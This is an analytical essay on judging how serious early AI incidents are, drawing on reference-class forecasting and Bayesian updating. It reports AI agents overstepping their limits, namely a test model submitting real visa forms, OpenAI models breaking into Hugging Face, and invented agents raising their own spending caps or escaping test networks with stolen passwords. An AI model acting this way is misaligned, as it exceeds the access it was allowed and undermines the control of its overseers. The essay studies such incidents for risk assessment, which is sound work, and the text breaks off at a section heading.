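# How to judge the seriousness of early AI incidents when comparison cases disagree

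## What it means to size an incident

Sizing an AI incident means estimating how large a danger it reveals, which is a separate and usually harder job than adding up the damage. This comes up whenever a developer reports that an AI system has failed in a new way. An analyst at a company, a regulator or a newspaper then has to say within days how much the event matters, while there is little visible harm and most of the facts are missing. The event may be a contained fault or an early sign of a danger that could grow, in the worst case to the scale of a whole civilization.

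*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case of this sort, which the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and used the real form there. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, some in May and others in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The incident did almost no damage, but a model that could not reach its test system used a real government system instead, and reasonable people can disagree about how much that matters.

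### Three quantities

Some of that disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. *Realized severity* is the harm the incident caused. *Potential severity* is the harm the same failure could cause under other plausible conditions, weighted by how likely those conditions are. The third quantity is how much the incident should change an estimate of what future systems will do in other places, with more ability and more access.

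An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A small pharmacy chain uses an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions by itself) to reorder stock, with a $500 limit on each order. One night the agent reaches the limit, finds the settings file that contains it, changes 500 to 5,000 and orders a pallet of bandages. A clerk notices in the morning and sends the bandages back, which costs $40 in postage.

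Realized severity is $40. For potential severity, suppose that a clerk catches the order on nine such nights out of ten, and that on the tenth nobody looks until the end of the month, when the agent has bought $20,000 of unwanted stock. The weighted figure is 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,036, a loss that would matter only to the pharmacy. The third quantity is much larger, because the agent removed a limit that people had set for it. If the same model also runs in hospitals and banks, or if the next version is better at finding settings files, the pharmacy has found a problem whose size has very little to do with the cost of the bandages.

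If the agent had instead ordered the pallet because the clerk typed an extra zero, the loss would still be $40, but the event would reveal almost nothing about future agents. Engineers can also learn very little from a serious injury, such as when a warehouse robot with a worn brake of a familiar kind breaks a worker's leg.

Public arguments about real incidents often switch between these three quantities. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Booth wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the immediate consequences were limited (realized severity) but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse (potential severity). In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, asked what to expect of far more powerful models if developers could not contain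 this one. His question is about the third quantity, so pointing to the small damage doesn't answer it. It is also a mistake to bring up future models to make the July damage sound greater than it was.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not yet done so. An *AI disaster*, the most serious category, disrupts a community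 or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD's companion page, *Name it to tame it*, lists dimensions of harm other than its amount, including whether the harm could recur and whether anyone can reverse it.

Perset and Aranda file near misses under hazards. On their wording the visa filings look like a hazard, since nobody has identified a harm.

Other record-keepers draw the line elsewhere. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on press reports and outside submissions, count any "alleged harm or near harm event" and record allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and reports that AIAAIC, another large repository, also admits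 events that only potentially cause harm, while the OECD's own monitor follows the narrower OECD definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports no consensus definition as of July 2025 and proposes a sequence that starts with a hazard, meaning a condition inside the system. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets the outside world, and then either a near miss or a harm event follows, both of which count as incidents.

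The visa filings are a hazard under the OECD's rule and plausibly an incident under Wei and Heim's, so any statistic about "AI incidents" depends on which rule the compiler followed. Entries would still be hard to classify under an agreed rule. Coders for the AI Incident Database marked 41 of an early batch of 100 entries as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44.

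A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last remaining safeguard. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, such as nuclear plants and airlines, value near misses as early warnings that do little harm. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* argues that they expose a weakness before it turns into an accident. A *precursor* is an event that completes part of the chain of failures leading to a known kind of accident. For example, if a reactor's main cooling pump stops and the backup starts normally, the plant has not come close to melting down, but one of the failures that could lead to a meltdown has occurred. Engineers can recognize a precursor because they have already worked out the accident it leads to. For a new kind of AI failure, there may be no agreed accident to work back from.

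### Comparison cases and rare losses

An analyst who cannot trace the chain usually compares the incident with past cases. The set of cases chosen for comparison is the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often some outcome occurs within that set. Suppose the analyst treats the visa filings as one more case of test software that reached a live server by mistake, and suppose that 2 in 1,000 such mistakes ended in serious harm. With a base rate of 0.2%, the analyst would see little reason for concern. Someone else might class the filings with cases in which an AI system got around an obstacle by a route that nobody had approved. Those cases are few and recent, so their base rate is unknown.

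Averages from past cases are also unreliable when losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. If nineteen incidents cost $1,000 each and a twentieth costs $10 million, the average loss rises from $1,000 to $500,950. An analyst who looked only at the average of the first nineteen would have had no warning of this increase.

This worry has a mathematical basis. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can reliably estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the sample, where "reliably" means to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. An analyst therefore has to assume something about the distribution's shape first. When the sample is a handful of AI failures, the estimate depends mostly on that assumption, which analysts generally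 make through their choice of comparison cases.

### Why early incidents are hard to size

The obvious problem is that there are few cases to compare. *Precluding rare outcomes by predicting their absence*, a paper on forecasting events such as revolutions and nuclear disasters, describes three difficulties this creates: the causes of one disaster often don't carry over to the next, there are too few examples to check a statistical model against, and models fitted to a few positive cases tend to predict values near zero and underestimate the risk. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but they cover everything from chatbots to cars. Self-driving cars are one of the better-documented categories, yet *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had only 75 incidents to work with over more than ten years, and 57% of the months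 contained none.

Incident counts are a poor guide to risk. Abraham and colleagues note that reports can rise because of more danger per use, more use, or more attention, and that the databases lack the figures to separate these. The count can also jump when someone examines a new set of logs. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The public count had been in the dozens a week earlier.

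AI systems also change between one case and the next. An aircraft model stays much the same for decades, so engineers can learn something about the planes now flying from an old fault. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, and models have since gone well beyond that. Abilities can also appear abruptly, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) stresses. A reassuring record from last year's models is therefore weak evidence about this year's. Rerunning the failure in a laboratory is of limited help because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note.

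Developers hold most of the relevant facts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that for most types of incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger before it does harm, and they have the least reason to report it. The paper calls this "detection asymmetry". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly notes that in 2026 the public learned of incidents through independent research and disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. This matters for sizing because an incident that looks new to outsiders may be one of many that developers have already seen. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the July intrusion, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.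 An OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". In aviation, by contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems, so an analyst there knows roughly how many are missing.

First reports also change. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, several experts told Booth that missing details, such as how long the agents had run, made the severity hard to judge. A fuller account five weeks later, covered by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, added facts central to the story. Delays can be far longer. In the self-driving data of Abraham and colleagues, the mean lag in reporting was 170 days. Early statements can also sound more authoritative as others repeat them. Abraham and colleagues describe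 an informal blog post on the AI Incident Database's site about deepfake fraud, which within four days had become a *Guardian* headline ending in "study finds".

### The two errors

An analyst sizing an early incident can overreact to a contained fault or underreact to the start of something larger. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

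Overreacting to an incident does harm beyond the money spent on the response. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. A harsh response can also reduce the information people share, since Wei and Heim observe that the prospect of fines deters voluntary reporting. False alarms also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that commentators panicked in July because they believed the industry's own story about powerful agents, whereas later reporting pointed to agents that nobody had properly restricted. Higgins may well be right about the panic, but lax restriction is still worth knowing about. It reveals at least as much about the people running the tests as about the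 models.

Underreacting to an incident that did little harm wastes a warning. The failure stays in place while developers build more capable systems and customers give them more access, and the next occurrence may do serious harm. Underreaction is worst under the conditions that Gomez and colleagues give for escalating before any harm appears, which include a short time to intervene and a high probability of severe, irreversible damage. The DeepMind plan accordingly rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where harms are severe, though it allows other risks to be deferred until more evidence is available.

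Neither overreacting nor underreacting is always the safer error. Suppose a response costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. If the incident means there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster, the expected loss is $10 million and the response is worth its cost, even though it will look unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the response costs ten times what it is expected to save. A single new incident rarely provides enough data to tell which estimate is right, and analysts who use different comparison cases can easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

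Several bodies of work bear on that gap. Philosophers and statisticians have studied how to choose comparison cases and how far one event should move an estimate. Security scholars have documented threats that governments exaggerated or missed, and safety researchers have examined how organizations interpret their near misses. There are also expert forecasts of AI risk and severity scales drafted for regulators. All of this work can be tested on a fair number of documented AI failures and alarms.

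## Choosing comparison cases: the reference class problem

Two analysts can agree on every fact about an incident and still reach very different judgments of its seriousness, because they compared it with different cases. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn's example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis die at different rates, so the estimate depends on which group Smith is compared with.

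The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949): use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. It is sensible advice for a life insurer with millions of records, but it often fails to pick out one class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the spectators, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. The narrowest class is Canadian former Boy Scouts, but Alfred is its only member, so it has no statistics. (The numbers happen to give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people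 paid, and he alone is in both groups, so he must have paid. With eleven payers the puzzle works.)

The same thing happens whenever someone takes the rule literally. A class of people who match an insurance applicant in every respect contains only the applicant. The insurer has to ignore some differences to get any data, and the rule doesn't determine which ones. The narrowest class for an AI incident might be "this model, with these tools, in this test environment", which usually has one member.

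Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every main interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens, so it depends on how the cases are divided. On the logical view, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends on what the evidence includes. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, and any actual set-up is of many kinds. Subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid the problem by permitting any consistent set of beliefs, but then probability offers no guidance about what to believe. If they add that beliefs should follow frequencies, they have to choose a reference class for those frequencies.

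Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, Smith has one probability of dying given his age and another given his illness, but no unconditional probability of dying. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no real problem if probabilities are the predictions of models. That may well remove the worry about which probability is the true one. But an analyst judging the seriousness of an incident still has to pick a model, and should at least state the reference class along with the estimate.

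### Reference class forecasting

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned the comparison of cases into a practical method. They distinguish singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People rely too much on singular information, even when they have little of it. The paper proposes a five-step correction and illustrates it with an editor who wants to predict how well a book will sell.

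The editor first chooses a reference class. Books by the same author may be too few and hardcover novels in general too varied, so books on the same topic might be a fair compromise. Next the editor finds how the class performed, say an average of 4,000 copies. The third step is the editor's own guess from reading the manuscript, which is 12,000. Fourth comes an estimate of how predictable sales are. If the editor could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means pure chance. Finally, the editor moves the guess toward the class average by that factor:

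4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If predictability were zero, the forecast would be the class average of 4,000, however good the manuscript seemed. For AI incidents, the estimate of predictability should be low, because nobody has a track record of looking at pairs of new AI failures and picking the one that will turn out worse. The procedure then moves the forecast most of the way to the class average, so the result depends almost entirely on which class is chosen.

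Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, in *Delusions of Success* (2003), call a forecast from the details of the case the "inside view" and a forecast from similar cases the "outside view". Kahneman had seen the difference on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known these figures when he gave his own optimistic guess. The team ignored the figures and finished eight years later.

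Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the method in three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it. Public works needed better forecasts. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years of data. The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg thinks it helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology. A city's first tram line is an example, because many other cities have already built trams.

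An AI incident often has no obvious reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that reference class forecasting may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky offer a partial remedy for the difficulty of finding a class, which is to compare a different quantity. For example, unrelated products are easier to compare by the percentage they went over budget than by their development costs. Similarly, although nobody can look up how much damage a new kind of AI agent will eventually do, investigators could count how often fixes for agents' misbehavior held for six months.

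Kahneman and Tversky reply that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many ordinary ones exceptional, which they say is usually not worth it. That is right for a publisher, who would end up with many unsold books. It is less persuasive when the exceptional case is a catastrophe and a false alarm means a week of investigation. An analyst then needs to know the upper end of the distribution more than its average, but Kahneman and Tversky warn that estimates of the extremes are unreliable when data are sparse.

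### The dispute over the "outside view"

The phrase "outside view" became popular among AI forecasters, and some of them came to regret it. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed dropping it in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had heard people apply it to extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. He complained that reference class forecasting had earned a good reputation in experiments and that people were using that reputation to justify habits nobody had tested. He didn't object to the habits themselves, as long as people named them.

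Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, agreed that the term was being abused but doubted that dropping it would help. He predicted that people would just say "reference class forecasting" instead, because they like being free to pick the class that gives the answer they want and then claim scientific backing for it. Under the rule he suggested, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. He argued that the successful experiments drew each new case "from the same bag" as the old ones. For example, people predicted how late they would be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they had been before.

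Another commenter replied that the difference is one of degree, since even next Christmas might differ from the last ten, and that other methods are just as open to wishful thinking. A later reviewer defended the old term, arguing that looking for patterns is a different activity from reasoning about mechanisms. Both have a point, but Yudkowsky's rule is still a useful check, and most comparisons for AI incidents fail it. Someone who cites Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion and the 2008 financial crisis is making an analogy, which may suggest a mechanism worth looking for but doesn't supply a base rate.

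David Manheim, a forecaster, objects to the word "the" in "the outside view". In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asks how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The class that seems most relevant, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons program, contains only Kim. Manheim argues that every class presupposes some model of what matters. In March 2020, for example, the previous decade's new diseases were a poor guide to COVID-19. Forecasters needed an epidemiological model, in which spread depends on control measures, to see which diseases were comparable.

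Manheim therefore recommends consulting many models. In a 2023 interview, Kahneman similarly suggested picking more than one class and looking at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. (Agreement is less reassuring when all the classes leave out the same thing, as any set of pre-2020 technologies might.) One reader of Manheim's post thought it didn't solve the reference class problem and offered $100 to anyone who could. Another thought the main issue was how to weight the classes. Manheim replied that weights were the wrong thing to focus on, and that a causal understanding of the subject makes the exact choice of class matter less.

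### Does AI risk have a reference class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is no usable reference class for the risk that AI causes human extinction. They call the difficulty "a matter of degree, not kind" and give examples in increasing order of difficulty. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitics is harder, although the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro belongs with other withdrawals from international agreements, or with forced currency conversions.

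Choosing a reference class for human extinction caused by AI is especially hard. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They point out that we have no data for AI like the data we have for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones even though no asteroid has wiped out humanity.

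A reader of the essay answered that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about something without precedent. They defend their position by saying that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for legislators, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. Their wider position treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies, which is itself a choice of reference class. *AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually.

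People have also often claimed, wrongly, that nothing compares with their case. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) describes rail forecasters who rejected benchmarks because they considered every project unique. The paper acknowledges that sites and designs differ, but the passenger shortfalls and cost overruns are statistically very similar. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found that among 219 projects, those whose managers saw them as more unusual tended to perform worse. The belief may not have caused the poor performance, since unusual projects may also be harder. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025) advises managers who can't find a similar project to break theirs into components and find comparisons for those.

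That last suggestion is the strongest reply for judging how serious an incident is. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record supports a precise probability of extinction, but few people making that judgment need one. They need to know whether the agent will get out again after the repair, whether other companies have the same gap, and how long an intrusion usually goes unnoticed. Records on questions like these exist or are accumulating. Adding up the components doesn't give the chance of catastrophe, because the step from a small failure to a very large one still has no precedent.

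### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert show that more data can solve the reference class problem under one condition. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both look accurate overall, but they often disagree. For 1,000 patients, model A predicts a clearly lower risk than model B, with an average of 30% from A and 50% from B. These patients form a reference class that nobody had thought to check, so the hospital counts how many returned. Whatever the count, at least one model's average must be wrong by 10 points or more, because the two averages are 20 points apart. If 480 patients (48%) returned, A's average was 18 points too low, and the hospital adds 18 points to A's predictions for this group.

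The procedure then finds the next region where the models disagree and repeats the correction. Each correction lowers a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must eventually end. By then, the two models rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 records would bring two fairly good models to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

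This method gives little help with a single unprecedented event, because it resolves disagreements by counting outcomes across a group. Roth and Tolbert say that the reference class problem remains for individual predictions. The theorem also assumes that all the records come from one stable population. AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of agent episodes in September 2026, which is about the right number, but those episodes probably come from different models with different permissions, and next year's models will differ again. Even when the method works, the two predictive models may still disagree about the remaining 5% of cases, which could easily include a new kind of failure.

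### One intrusion in four classes

In an invented incident, a company gives an AI agent a programming task inside a closed test network. The agent finds a misconfigured server, reaches the internet through it, uses a stolen password to enter another firm's system and copies a file that helps with the task. An engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down. Nobody had authorized any of this, and the damage is slight. An analyst could reasonably put the event in any of four classes.

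One comparison class is the **software fault**. A person misconfigured the server, and engineers can find, reproduce and repair the error. But an ordinary bug doesn't try a second route after someone blocks the first. If this is the right class, the problem should not recur after the repair, except at other companies with the same unfixed misconfiguration.

**Cyber intrusion.** The agent used a stolen password and an unwatched connection, as a human intruder would have, and the victim's defenses and logs are the same in both cases. The motives differ, since the agent was trying to get a file for its task, not to sell data or demand a ransom. The economics also differ, because a criminal gang has limited working hours, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent. An analyst who chose this class would expect investigators to find that the break-in began earlier and reached further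 than first reported, and would check whether the intruder had left a way back in.

An early AI incident can be compared to an industrial near miss, in which several safeguards fail in sequence and the last one holds. The organization will run similar tests next week under the same deadlines, so the sequence should recur. Usually someone will catch it, but occasionally nobody will. The comparison breaks down because an AI agent, unlike a leaking chemical, can search for a way past the next safeguard. Suppose there are three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If an agent that can defeat the first safeguard can defeat each of the others half the time, all three fail once in 40. An analyst who assumed independence, as in a well-designed plant, would underestimate the chance of all three failing by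 a factor of 25.

One reference class is the first cases of a self-spreading hazard. An AI incident could belong here because software is easy to copy, and an agent that steals passwords or computing power in one place could use them to enter the next. The seriousness of a case in this class depends mainly on how many new cases each case causes. If each causes two, one case leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. If each causes half a case on average, the chain dies out after an average of two cases, including the first. The agent in the example made no copies of itself, and it stopped when the engineer cut it off. A large model also needs expensive hardware, which limits where copies could run. On these facts the match is poor, but it would become a good one if investigators found a second intrusion that the first had made possible.

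A cluster of similar incidents wouldn't be enough to show that a hazard spreads by itself. If ten companies run the same model with the same weakness, all ten may have an intrusion in the same month without any one causing another, much as ten diners may fall ill from one bad batch of oysters. Withdrawing the model would end such a cluster, but a hazard that spreads by itself would continue.

The four classes therefore differ on points that investigators can check within weeks: whether the agent tries a new route after the repair, whether it kept any access, and whether one intrusion led to another. It makes sense to check these before combining the classes into a single number. No class has members that become more capable every few months, so all four may understate what a later model would do.

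### Tests of a good class

In a good reference class, the mechanism that produced the outcomes in the old cases is also at work in the new one. Conspicuous features can mislead. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, whom a white woman once ordered to fetch her coat. She classed him by race because most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. She could have identified the staff by their uniforms, which all the attendants wore and he didn't. Like race in this story, "it involved AI" and "it involved hacking" are conspicuous features, but whether the agent looks for a new route when someone blocks the old one is a better predictor of what will happen next.

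Comparison cases should also have the same limits on growth as the new case. The analyst should ask what stopped the past cases from getting bigger, and whether the same thing would stop this one. A warehouse fire goes out when it runs out of things to burn, and a burglar can commit only so many burglaries before he has to sleep. If the new case lacks the limit that held in the old ones, it could turn out worse than any of them, and an estimate based on their average will be too low. A comparison can also make the estimate too high. Comparing an AI agent with a virus assumes that the agent can multiply wherever it lands, which is wrong if it runs only on a few thousand specialized machines whose owners can switch it off.

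Finally, the analyst should write down which cases count, and which outcome to compare, before looking up how the cases ended. Later adjustments need the same discipline, since *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that they can bring the original bias back in and should rest on strong evidence that the new project really differs. Choosing cases without knowing their outcomes is hard to do fully, because anyone who works on AI risk already knows how Chernobyl ended. A mechanical rule helps, such as taking every intrusion reported to one agency in one year, including the hundreds that were forgotten because little came of them.

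## How much one incident should change an estimate

A reference class supplies a starting estimate, and the incident then gives the analyst a reason to change it. Bayes' rule determines how large the change should be. The rule is simplest with odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

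new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under hypothesis A ÷ its probability under hypothesis B).

If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however alarming the observation is. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made a similar point about the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. People around him were saying it proved that current alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) doesn't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had never given some of the models that training. If he was right, the break-in was equally likely whether or not the training works, so it isn't evidence either way. Scott Alexander, who quoted him in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, found the reminder useful but called it a guess.

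In this illustrative example, an analyst gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that AI agents escaping from tests are a *growing hazard*, meaning that later models will do the same thing with much worse results. The other 90% goes to *ordinary fault*, meaning that escapes will stay about as harmful as they are now. Then an agent escapes. The analyst judges that an escape by this date had a 0.9 probability if the hazard is growing and a 0.3 probability if escapes are ordinary faults. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds of a growing hazard from 1:9 to 3:9 and its probability from 10% to 25%. That is a large change from one event, although *ordinary fault* is still three times as likely.

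### Cowen and Alexander on the July intrusion

In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how much the real incident should change people's views, and listed three possible updates. The incident came sooner than he expected and the story was more dramatic, which is a reason to worry more. But the "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to have performed well and, as far as anyone could tell, the incident harmed nobody, which are both reasons to worry less. Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate" and complained that few people were paying attention to the two reassuring points.

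Alexander thought the last of these was a bad argument and answered it with three analogies. A doctor finds early-stage cancer, and the first symptom the patient notices is a mild cough. The first bomb at Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a battleship. The first cloud of a forecast hurricane brings light rain. In each case it would be silly to conclude that the danger is small. Cancers and hurricanes start weak and get stronger, and later bombs in an air raid can kill people even if the first one doesn't.

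The analogies are a little unfair because they assume the diagnosis is already known. A patient who knows about the tumor learns almost nothing from a mild cough, but someone who has only the cough should take some comfort, since most mild coughs are colds. Alexander would say that we have had the diagnosis since what happened in July. Before then it was just barely plausible that AI would not "go rogue" and hack people, and now everyone knows that it can. To argue that the danger will grow, he relies on the steady improvement of AI since 2017. That is good evidence that later agents will be more able, but weaker evidence that developers' controls will fall behind, which the growing-hazard hypothesis also needs.

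Comparing likelihoods narrows the disagreement. Suppose the first publicly known escape would hurt nobody with probability 0.85 if the hazard is growing and 0.95 if it is an ordinary fault. If nobody is hurt, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89, which lowers the 25% estimate that the hazard is growing to about 23%. The estimate should therefore fall, as Cowen says, though Alexander is right that the change should be tiny.

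But if the growing-hazard hypothesis had predicted early harm, it might have given a harmless first escape a chance of only 0.3. The ratio would then be 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, and the lack of injuries would lower the 25% to about 10%, roughly the analyst's estimate before the escape. The dispute therefore depends on what each hypothesis predicted before July.

People who worry about AI had predicted different things, so it helps to separate their hypotheses. We can split the 25% equally between a *slow* version, in which early escapes are mostly harmless, and a *fast* version, in which a capable agent does serious damage at its first opportunity. The probability of a harmless escape is 0.85 under the slow version and 0.3 under the fast one. After a harmless escape, the probability of the slow version stays at about 12%, while that of the fast version drops from 12.5% to about 4%. Cowen's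 point therefore has real force against people who had expected the first escape to be a disaster, but very little against those who had expected a series of small escapes.

If an injury would have made the analyst more worried, its absence must make the analyst at least slightly less worried. In the first set of figures, an injury has a probability of 0.15 under growing hazard and 0.05 under ordinary fault, so its overall probability was 7.5%. An injury would have raised the estimated probability of growing hazard from 25% to 50%, and its absence lowers it to 23%. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.075 × 50% + 0.925 × 23%, which is the original 25%. The decrease is small because the larger increase was unlikely. An analyst who would have treated an injury as evidence of danger but ignores its absence is making a mistake, though in this case the estimate is off by only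 two percentage points.

Accounts of what people expected differ. Alexander wrote that the intrusion "should have been the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who knew the literature on AI risk, and he was puzzled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". But the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who knows that literature well, called it "far more severe than I expected" in a passage that Import AI (2026) quoted. Both wrote after the incident, when it is easy to misremember what one expected, so forecasts written in advance would be much better evidence.

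Any number of mild AI incidents is consistent with the theory that each one is the first light rain of a hurricane. People who believe the hazard is growing could make that theory testable by predicting when serious harm will occur, as a weather forecaster predicts when a storm will arrive. For example, they could predict that an escaped agent will cost some outside company more than $10 million by the end of 2027, and say how much their confidence would fall if that didn't happen.

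Alexander disputed the facts behind Cowen's point about Chinese cyber-defense, saying that the Chinese model had not defended anything. In his account, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, got everything they wanted and left. Hugging Face then used the Chinese model to work out from the records what had happened, and it explained some technical details without identifying the culprit. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* supports him on the main point, since it describes the company running the model, GLM 5.2, to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. Alexander may understate the human defense, because OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the agent. But this doesn't help Cowen, because the model only read the logs afterwards. If it had stopped the intruder, that would have been good evidence that cheap tools can keep such incidents small. Its actual use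 is evidence only that they can help with an investigation.

"Indeterminate" is a fair word for three updates with no numbers attached, but it doesn't mean "zero". Alexander had accused Cowen of a similar mistake earlier in their argument, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he mocked inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Cowen doesn't make that inference in his list for July.

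### Why well-prepared people update less

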